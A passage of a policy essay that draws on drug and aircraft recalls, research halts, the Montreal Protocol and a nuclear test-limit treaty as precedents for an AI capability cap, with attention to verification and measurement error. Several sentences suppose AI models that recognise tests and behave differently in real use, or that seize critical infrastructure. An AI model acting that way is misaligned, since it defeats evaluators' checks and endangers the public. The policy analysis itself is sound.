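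### How a regulator withdraws a product

Before a medicine reaches the US market, its maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its benefits outweigh its risks, as GoodRx explains. An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify each new design. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before manufacture (Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*). On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Texas under its own certification. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

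Once a product is on sale, evidence of harm comes from accident reports, complaints, doctors and further trials. The regulator or the manufacturer then has to decide whether this evidence meets a legal standard. For cars, the standard is a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the manufacturer must report such a defect to the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days, write to the owners within 60 days and generally repair the cars free of charge. It then reports how many cars it has repaired, quarterly for two years and annually for three more.

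The FDA usually asks the company to recall a medicine. According to an older FDA manual, agency staff assess the hazard, assign the recall to one of three classes of seriousness, check that the company's warnings are working and close the case once the company has dealt with the stock. A company can usually bring a product back if it fixes the fault and satisfies the regulator.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than older drugs, so it ran a trial, VIGOR, in which 8,076 arthritis patients took either Vioxx or naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that patients on Vioxx had about half as much serious gut damage as those on naproxen, but more heart attacks. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, Merck could not tell from the results whether Vioxx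 caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

Merck had the results in March 2000. FDA staff wrote two reports on the possible heart risk in February 2001, but the agency asked only for added precautions on the label (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*).

Patient records might have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk earlier, though two later studies disagree about when. One found about 4.5 times the expected rate of heart attacks in European records by the third quarter of 2000, based on fewer than 50 heart attacks (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). In British records, the extra risk became statistically significant only in the drug's third year on the market, when it was 46% (*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*).

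A Merck trial meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon settled the question. This time the comparison group took a placebo, and heart attacks and strokes were more common among Vioxx users after 18 months of treatment. According to an FDA public health advisory (2004), Merck told the agency on 27 September 2004 that the trial's safety board wanted to stop it early. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide three days later.

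The FDA did not require Merck to withdraw Vioxx, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). PBS (2004) reported that Merck believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but said it withdrew the drug because other treatments were available. Merck had to show that Vioxx was safe enough to be approved, but to force a withdrawal afterwards, the FDA would have had to show that it was not. The FDA also could not order a new label or another trial for a drug already on sale until Congress gave it those powers in 2007.

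Withdrawing a medicine works because patients use up their supply within weeks, but withdrawing Vioxx did not help the people it had already harmed. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate in November 2004 that as many as 139,000 Americans might have suffered serious side effects and that 30% to 40% of them had probably died, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. He and his colleagues had estimated from the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health insurer that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationally (BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says*).

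About 27% of the heart disease cases in that study were fatal, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. If the same share of the estimated national cases were fatal, roughly 24,000 to 38,000 people died, somewhat fewer than Graham's testimony implies. All these figures are extrapolated from one insurer's members, and doctors usually cannot tell whether the drug caused a particular patient's heart attack.

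In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Merck never brought it back.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had added software called MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it behaved close to a stall. A faulty reading from a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air could make MCAS force the plane into a dive, as Business Jet Traveler explains.

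The FAA warned airlines of this danger in November 2018 but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still judged that a warning to pilots would be enough for the time being.

After the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines grounded its Boeing 737 MAX planes. China was the first country to ground the model, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, still said there was no basis for grounding the planes, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Canada grounded them on 13 March, and the United States followed within hours, after some 40 other countries had done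 so (Miller and Gillies, Associated Press, 2019).

Elwell said new evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes. Regulators elsewhere had acted without waiting for that evidence. In effect, they required proof that the plane was safe, while the FAA required evidence of a shared fault.

The groundings eventually covered the whole fleet, 393 aircraft by the count in Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. An airliner has a registration number and depends on airports and air traffic control, so an airline could not have kept flying one in secret.

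After a 20-month review, the FAA signed an order on 18 November 2020 that let the planes return to service. Airlines first had to retrain their pilots, separate some wiring, test-fly each plane and install software that compared two sensors and stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly. The FAA also inspected newly built planes itself instead of leaving this to Boeing. Each country made its own decision. Europe approved the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

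### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 and analysed 956 crashes, excluding 489, for instance because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, a Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In the other 256, the car left the road on a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

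NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla in October 2023. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla agreed on 12 December to recall 2,031,220 cars, although it disputed the findings. NHTSA could have ordered a recall instead, but it would have had to defend the order if Tesla went to court.

Tesla sent out a software update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in. The update included larger warnings, stricter checks that drivers were paying attention, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It had reached 90% of the cars by Tesla's first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

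It was less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding 20 crashes of the same kinds in updated cars. Part of the fix was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024)).

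Two million cars would have some crashes even if the fix had made them much safer, so twenty crashes do not prove that it failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles people had driven on Autopilot with and without the update. A regulator would face the same problem if an AI developer added a safeguard to a hosted model. It could easily confirm that every user had the safeguard, but would need separate evidence that the safeguard prevented harm.

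### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Its grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023). The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the full video at first. Cruise denied this, but later admitted sending federal investigators a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine.

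California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately if there is an "unreasonable risk to public safety", and a suspension has no set length (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Cruise could appeal or apply to have its permits restored. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and changed its software, but never resumed its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

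NHTSA spent 28 months investigating Tesla and studied nearly a thousand crashes before it got a recall. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks after a single crash. It could act faster partly because Cruise needed a permit to operate and Tesla did not. Cruise also owned its small fleet, so the suspension did not affect millions of private owners.

| Case | Trigger | Who had to prove what | Time to action | Reach | Outcome |
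|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | A trial showed more heart attacks and strokes | After approval, the FDA had to show danger, but Merck acted first | About four and a half years after VIGOR | All sales worldwide | Never returned |
| 737 MAX | Two similar crashes | Regulators could act first; Boeing then had to show that its fix worked | In the US, four and a half months after the first crash and three days after the second | The whole fleet | Back in the US after 20 months, with changes |
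| Tesla Autopilot | Crashes involving inattentive drivers | NHTSA had to show an unreasonable risk, but Tesla agreed to a recall | 28 months after the investigation began | 98.8% of cars by the end of 2025 | Stayed in use, with an inquiry into the fix |
| Cruise | One serious injury and a dispute over the video | The DMV had to find an unreasonable risk; Cruise then had to win its permits back | 22 days | All its driverless cars in California | Driverless taxi service never resumed |

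### Why many recalled cars stay unrepaired

Most car recalls still need the owner to visit a dealer, and many owners never do. NHTSA measures the result as follows:

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

Major carmakers had repaired 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarterly report, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). This rate excludes vehicles known to have been scrapped or exported. The average for 2024 recalls was higher, at 73.4%. The manufacturers supply these numbers, and NHTSA cannot check them independently.

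About 80% of recalled cars are repaired when owners hear within 60 days that a repair is available, compared with about 50% when they have to wait more than a year. Older cars are less likely to be repaired, because they have often changed hands and their owners seldom visit the original dealers. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Owners who get a recall letter can also ignore it, since federal law does not require individual owners to have the repair done.

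A great deal of effort can raise the repair rate. Faulty Takata airbags have killed at least 27 people in the United States. NHTSA made carmakers contact owners at least monthly, and some companies offered loan cars and repairs at the owner's home. GAO reported that carmakers had repaired almost 80% of the affected cars by January 2024.

An incomplete recall is worthwhile for cars, because each repair leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road. But anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight AI model can make as many more as they like, so deleting 98.8% of the copies might achieve very little.

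### Acting before anyone is hurt

Product recalls are in some ways a poor model for a capability cap. Regulators in these cases could count deaths and crashes, identify most of the products, and compare them with a safer alternative. If 10 in 1,000 patients on a placebo have a heart attack and 15 in 1,000 on a drug do, the drug appears to cause five more heart attacks per 1,000 patients. Nobody can make that calculation for a model that has not yet been trained, so a cap would have to rest on a forecast. Opponents can reasonably ask why AI companies should face a ban without the evidence of harm that preceded action against Merck or Boeing.

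Supporters of caps draw the opposite conclusion from the same cases. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after 346 people had died. Society survived those delays, but there might be no chance to correct the mistake if an AI system took control of critical infrastructure or helped somebody start a pandemic.

Regulators sometimes act on a warning. In January 2013 the FAA grounded another new Boeing aircraft, the 787, after battery fires that killed nobody, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The planes returned about three months later with a redesigned battery system. The attack on Hugging Face was a similar warning, and an AI regulator with the FAA's powers could have stopped OpenAI's trials until the company had isolated its agents properly. But a halt to fix a particular fault is easier to justify than a limit on what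 all developers may build.

The MAX also shows how hard it can be to act on a forecast alone. After one crash, the FAA had emergency powers and an estimate of 15 more crashes, but it let the planes keep flying. An AI agency with no accident to study would probably hesitate even longer. This is a reason to write the limit into law in advance, so that officials don't have to decide under pressure whether a forecast is convincing enough.

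Approval before sale is a closer parallel to a capability cap than a recall is. The company must produce evidence before the public is exposed, and the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Amodei's comparison of frontier models with aircraft rests on this idea. Even earlier, a drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can block the trial. The AI equivalent would be requiring permission to train a model or use it internally.

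However, Vioxx and the MAX had both passed this kind of review. Tests before approval can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. A product that fails at a rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. An AI model that handled a million tasks a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence if the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently in real use.

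Approval would also be harder to organise for AI. The FDA judges a medicine for stated uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Testing a new drug usually takes years, but AI developers replace their models within months, so a review as slow as a drug's would amount to a ban.

An approval system also differs from a fixed cap. The FDA must approve a drug, however powerful, if the company provides adequate evidence that it is safe and effective. Approval for AI would likewise let a developer build a more capable model once it had shown it could control the model, whereas a fixed cap would forbid that model even if the evidence for its safety were excellent.

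## Halts to research, phase-outs of chemicals and limits on weapon tests

Scientists and governments have sometimes limited an activity no matter who carried it out, which is closer to a capability cap than recalling one company's product. In some cases they acted on a forecast of harm, before anyone had been hurt.

### The recombinant DNA halt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described his work combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. They worried that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people, though nobody knew whether this could happen.

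In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers to stop two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter did not ask researchers to stop joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but said this should "not be undertaken lightly", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. There was no penalty for ignoring the letter, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

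The halt lasted about seven months. *Trust in Science* reports that scientists refined and partly lifted the ban when they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They matched precautions to the estimated risk, so riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear.

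The people who called for the halt wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next. Few companies had money at stake, whereas the companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter were competing commercially.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. Biologists do this routinely, but in 2011 two teams alarmed many of their colleagues by making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax, added to the worry.

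That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

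The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of experiments likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic viruses. The scope of the review depended on which experiments met that description. NIH had earlier decided that the pause did not cover certain bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan through an American nonprofit. In 2024 a senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research there in the generic sense, but not in the sense used in the federal rules.

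A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that officials missed the deadline. The United States Government (2026) released its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* in July 2026.

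The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous. The research might make a biological agent more harmful, or help it spread more easily, infect new hosts, resist treatment or evade detection, or overcome immunity or a vaccine. It might also make hosts more susceptible or recreate an extinct agent. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Without that condition, the ban might cover vaccine makers who adapt flu viruses to grow in chicken eggs.

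Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules were based on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easy to apply but omits pathogens that nobody has thought to add. The new definition covers these but depends much more on judgement. The policy prohibits funding for an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and sends one that "could potentially" have that outcome to an independent review body. It gives no numerical threshold, so experts who agree that the chance is 5% could reasonably disagree about which rule applies. Institutions and researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report that their work has become dangerous.

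The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The government could answer that a laboratory accident might start a pandemic, so someone should review the most worrying experiments before they begin.

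The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even if scientists use a computer model to design a new pathogen, but it applies once they propose to make the pathogen. The White House will also set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

Both the 2014 pause and the 2026 ban work through federal funding. The new policy encourages institutions that don't receive it to adopt similar checks, but says that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Cutting off grants is a strong sanction against a university laboratory, but it would hardly affect a frontier AI company, which gets its money from investors and customers.

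### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still establishing that CFCs had caused the hole, and without requiring proof that a particular producer had injured anyone.

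The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries, which had longer, froze their use in 1999, cut it by 50% in 2005 and 85% in 2007, and stopped in 2010, apart from a few exempted uses such as asthma inhalers.

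Substitutes made these cuts affordable. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out, and it could sell customers the replacements. One group of replacements still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs, and the parties later agreed to phase it out. Another group turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed to cut back their use. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped factories in developing countries switch to substitutes.

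The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Once a chemical was on the list, the parties could tighten its schedule by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus, and the change bound everyone without each parliament having to ratify it.

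### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

In 2016 scientists noticed a problem with CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly in foam, according to the University of Bristol's *Tracking and tackling unreported CFC emissions*. Sunlight destroys about 1/52 of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so scientists can estimate how much is still being released:

yearly emissions ≈ amount in the air ÷ 52 − yearly fall in that amount

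The air held about 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, and sunlight would destroy about 106,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total fell by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 56,000 tonnes. If it fell by only 37,000, they must have been about 69,000. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators still leak. But those leaks should shrink as the stock ages, and emissions rose after 2012.

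Researchers published this finding in 2018, but global averages could not show where the gas came from. Researchers traced part of the increase to eastern China by comparing readings from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how the wind had carried the air there. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, out of a global increase of 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, puts eastern China's share at 40–60% or more. Too few stations were in the right places to locate the rest.

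The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, says representatives of Chinese foam companies told its investigators that CFC-11 was in widespread use. It also had foam samples tested in a laboratory. The Chinese authorities then shut down illegal production facilities. Between 2017 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by thousands of tonnes a year, a drop at least comparable to the original rise, according to Empa's *International team to tackle atmospheric pollution*.

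Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* dates the start of the new emissions to 2013. It therefore took about three years for anyone to notice them and six to publicly trace a large part of them. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay because it changes over decades, but six years of undetected work on a forbidden AI model would probably defeat the purpose of a cap.

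### A limit of 150 kilotons

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing any weapon underground with a yield (the energy released by the explosion) above the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty is the closest precedent for a cap on measured performance, because it limited the energy a weapon could release in a test without restricting the weapon's design or materials.

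The 150-kiloton limit owed more to politics than to what monitors could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, and the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Monitors could have checked any of these limits, and the highest interfered least with American weapons. The limit did not take effect until March 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested prototypes with yields about two to seven times the limit, and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. AI developers might likewise rush to finish large models if a law gave them long notice of a cap.

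Each country had to judge the other's tests from a distance. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Stations abroad measured the size of the waves and averaged the results to get a magnitude, which analysts converted into a yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield in kilotons)

A and B come from explosions of known yield, and they depend on the rock. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give formulas for both sites that show how much this matters. At Semipalatinsk, a lawful test of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of:

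4.45 + 0.75 × log(150) = 6.08

In the Nevada formula, A is 3.92 and B is 0.81. An analyst who used it for the same explosion would get:

yield = 10^((6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81) ≈ 470 kilotons

### How an error became an accusation

American analysts knew about the difference. In 1965 they had used the Nevada formula on an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska and estimated it at 300 kilotons. But when the US Air Force's scientific panel adopted a correction for Soviet tests in 1977, it chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. By the formulas above, half the correction would still make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like about 265 kilotons. Through most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

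Random error made seismic estimates less reliable still. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 kilotons or less and the same chance of reading 600 or more, and a country that cheated could not control the error. Some officials nonetheless told Congress that the factor of two would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply.

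Analysts could also reduce random error by measuring several kinds of seismic wave:

combined uncertainty factor = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

Here K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of independent methods. Three independent methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give a combined uncertainty factor of about 1.5. But averaging does not remove the error from a wrong correction for the rock. Correcting that error requires a test of known yield at the site.

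The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Of more than 200 Soviet tests, about ten had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same methods put about as many American tests above it. This would be expected if both countries sometimes tested close to the limit and neither cheated. Van der Vink directed that study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site, so their article is not an independent check. However, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had also found that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

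### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield to within a factor of about 1.3.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The aim was to compare methods and agree on how to verify the treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. In a 1988 statement kept by the Reagan Library, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, its "preferred method", was effective. CORRTEX had reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. Neither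 government treated this as a violation, because a reading slightly over the limit was well within the method's error.

Visits and data exchanges settled the technical part of the dispute. In 1990 the US government stopped describing Soviet violations as likely, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. A new protocol allowed on-site measurement of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

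The dispute was partly political. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements to delay one. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX needs preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect secret tests, and discussing it took time away from work on a complete ban. Opponents of an AI cap could likewise use imperfect measurements to delay it, and overcautious supporters could repeat the Air Force panel's mistake.

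Both countries observed the limit for 14 years before it was ratified, and they carried out about 500 tests in that period. But the limit restrained them less and less, because more accurate missiles reduced the need for large warheads and engineers got better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from a smaller test. Better algorithms would weaken a compute cap in a similar way.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It has 179 parties but is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even so, countries have carried out fewer than 12 tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945.

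That restraint is now in doubt. In February 2026 an American official accused China of muffling a small nuclear test in an underground cavity in 2020, and said the United States was ready to carry out small tests of its own (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China denied the accusation. The treaty's monitoring organisation had detected nothing, but its network can only detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A ban on all tests leaves room for disputes about very small ones, which a limit of 150 kilotons avoided.

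### What made the limits hold

| Case | Trigger | Who had to prove what | Time to action | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fear of an escape | Nobody at first; researchers then had to contain risky work | About three years after Berg's talk in Sicily | Two types of experiment, with no known breach | Replaced by safety rules after seven months |
| Gain-of-function pause | Flu experiments and laboratory accidents | Officials had to find an urgent need to exempt a project | About three years after the flu experiments | Federally funded work on three kinds of virus | Replaced by reviews in 2017; new funding ban in 2026 |
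| CFCs | A prediction, then the ozone hole | Countries had to report and justify exemptions | 13 years after the prediction | Nearly all production | Permanent, with some illegal production |
| Large nuclear tests | The arms race and a summit that needed a result | Each country had to detect the other's violations | 21 months from signature to effect | American and Soviet underground weapon tests | Observed, then overtaken by a halt to testing |

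A measurable quantity helped most in the two international cases. Governments argued about how to measure kilotons, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. American officials, by contrast, have spent more than a decade redefining dangerous gain-of-function research. Training compute is a good physical measure for AI, but the measures of capability are all disputed. The test treaty is a useful model for handling measurement error. Its negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year would not count as violations, and the parties eventually calibrated their instruments together. A cap on a capability index could include a similar margin, and joint tests of the same models could calibrate the index.

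Breaches of an AI cap would be much harder to detect from outside. CFC-11 drifts to foreign monitoring stations and the shock of a large explosion travels through the Earth, but a data centre gives off no comparable sign of what its chips are computing.

The small number of actors makes a cap on AI more feasible, at least for now. Two governments could settle the test limit, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. AI also has few leading developers and chipmakers, but the falling cost of a given capability is likely to bring in more developers. These could include small firms that need only computers, whereas making CFC-11 requires chemical equipment.

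Substitutes are harder to judge. Refrigerators work about as well with replacements for CFCs, but a less capable model is by definition a poorer substitute for a more capable one. Specialised AI systems could still do some of what people want from more powerful general ones, such as finding medicines or reading scans. They would not satisfy a company that wants to automate all office work or a government that wants military superiority.

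A set procedure for changing the rules would be the easiest of the conditions for lawmakers to copy. The Montreal Protocol started with a partial cut that countries could accept, and its voting rule let them deepen the cut as the science and the substitutes improved. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto, which may be necessary to get either country to sign but would make the treaty slower to respond to new algorithms.

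Supporters of caps can point out that neither international agreement had all these conditions at the start. Governments promised to halve their use of CFCs before industry had a replacement for every use, which gave companies a reason to develop the missing ones. The superpowers kept to the 150-kiloton limit for years before they agreed on how to check it. On this view, a modest AI cap could come first and would create demand for better measurement and inspection.

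Opponents can reply that these limits lasted because the participants gave up fairly little. Biologists lost seven months, consumers kept their refrigerators, and American officials chose a test limit that spared their own weapons programme. A strict AI cap would deny companies and governments the ability they are competing for. This objection is stronger against a permanent, low ceiling than against a short pause or a limit set somewhat above today's models, although a limit that barely restricts developers may also do little to reduce the danger.
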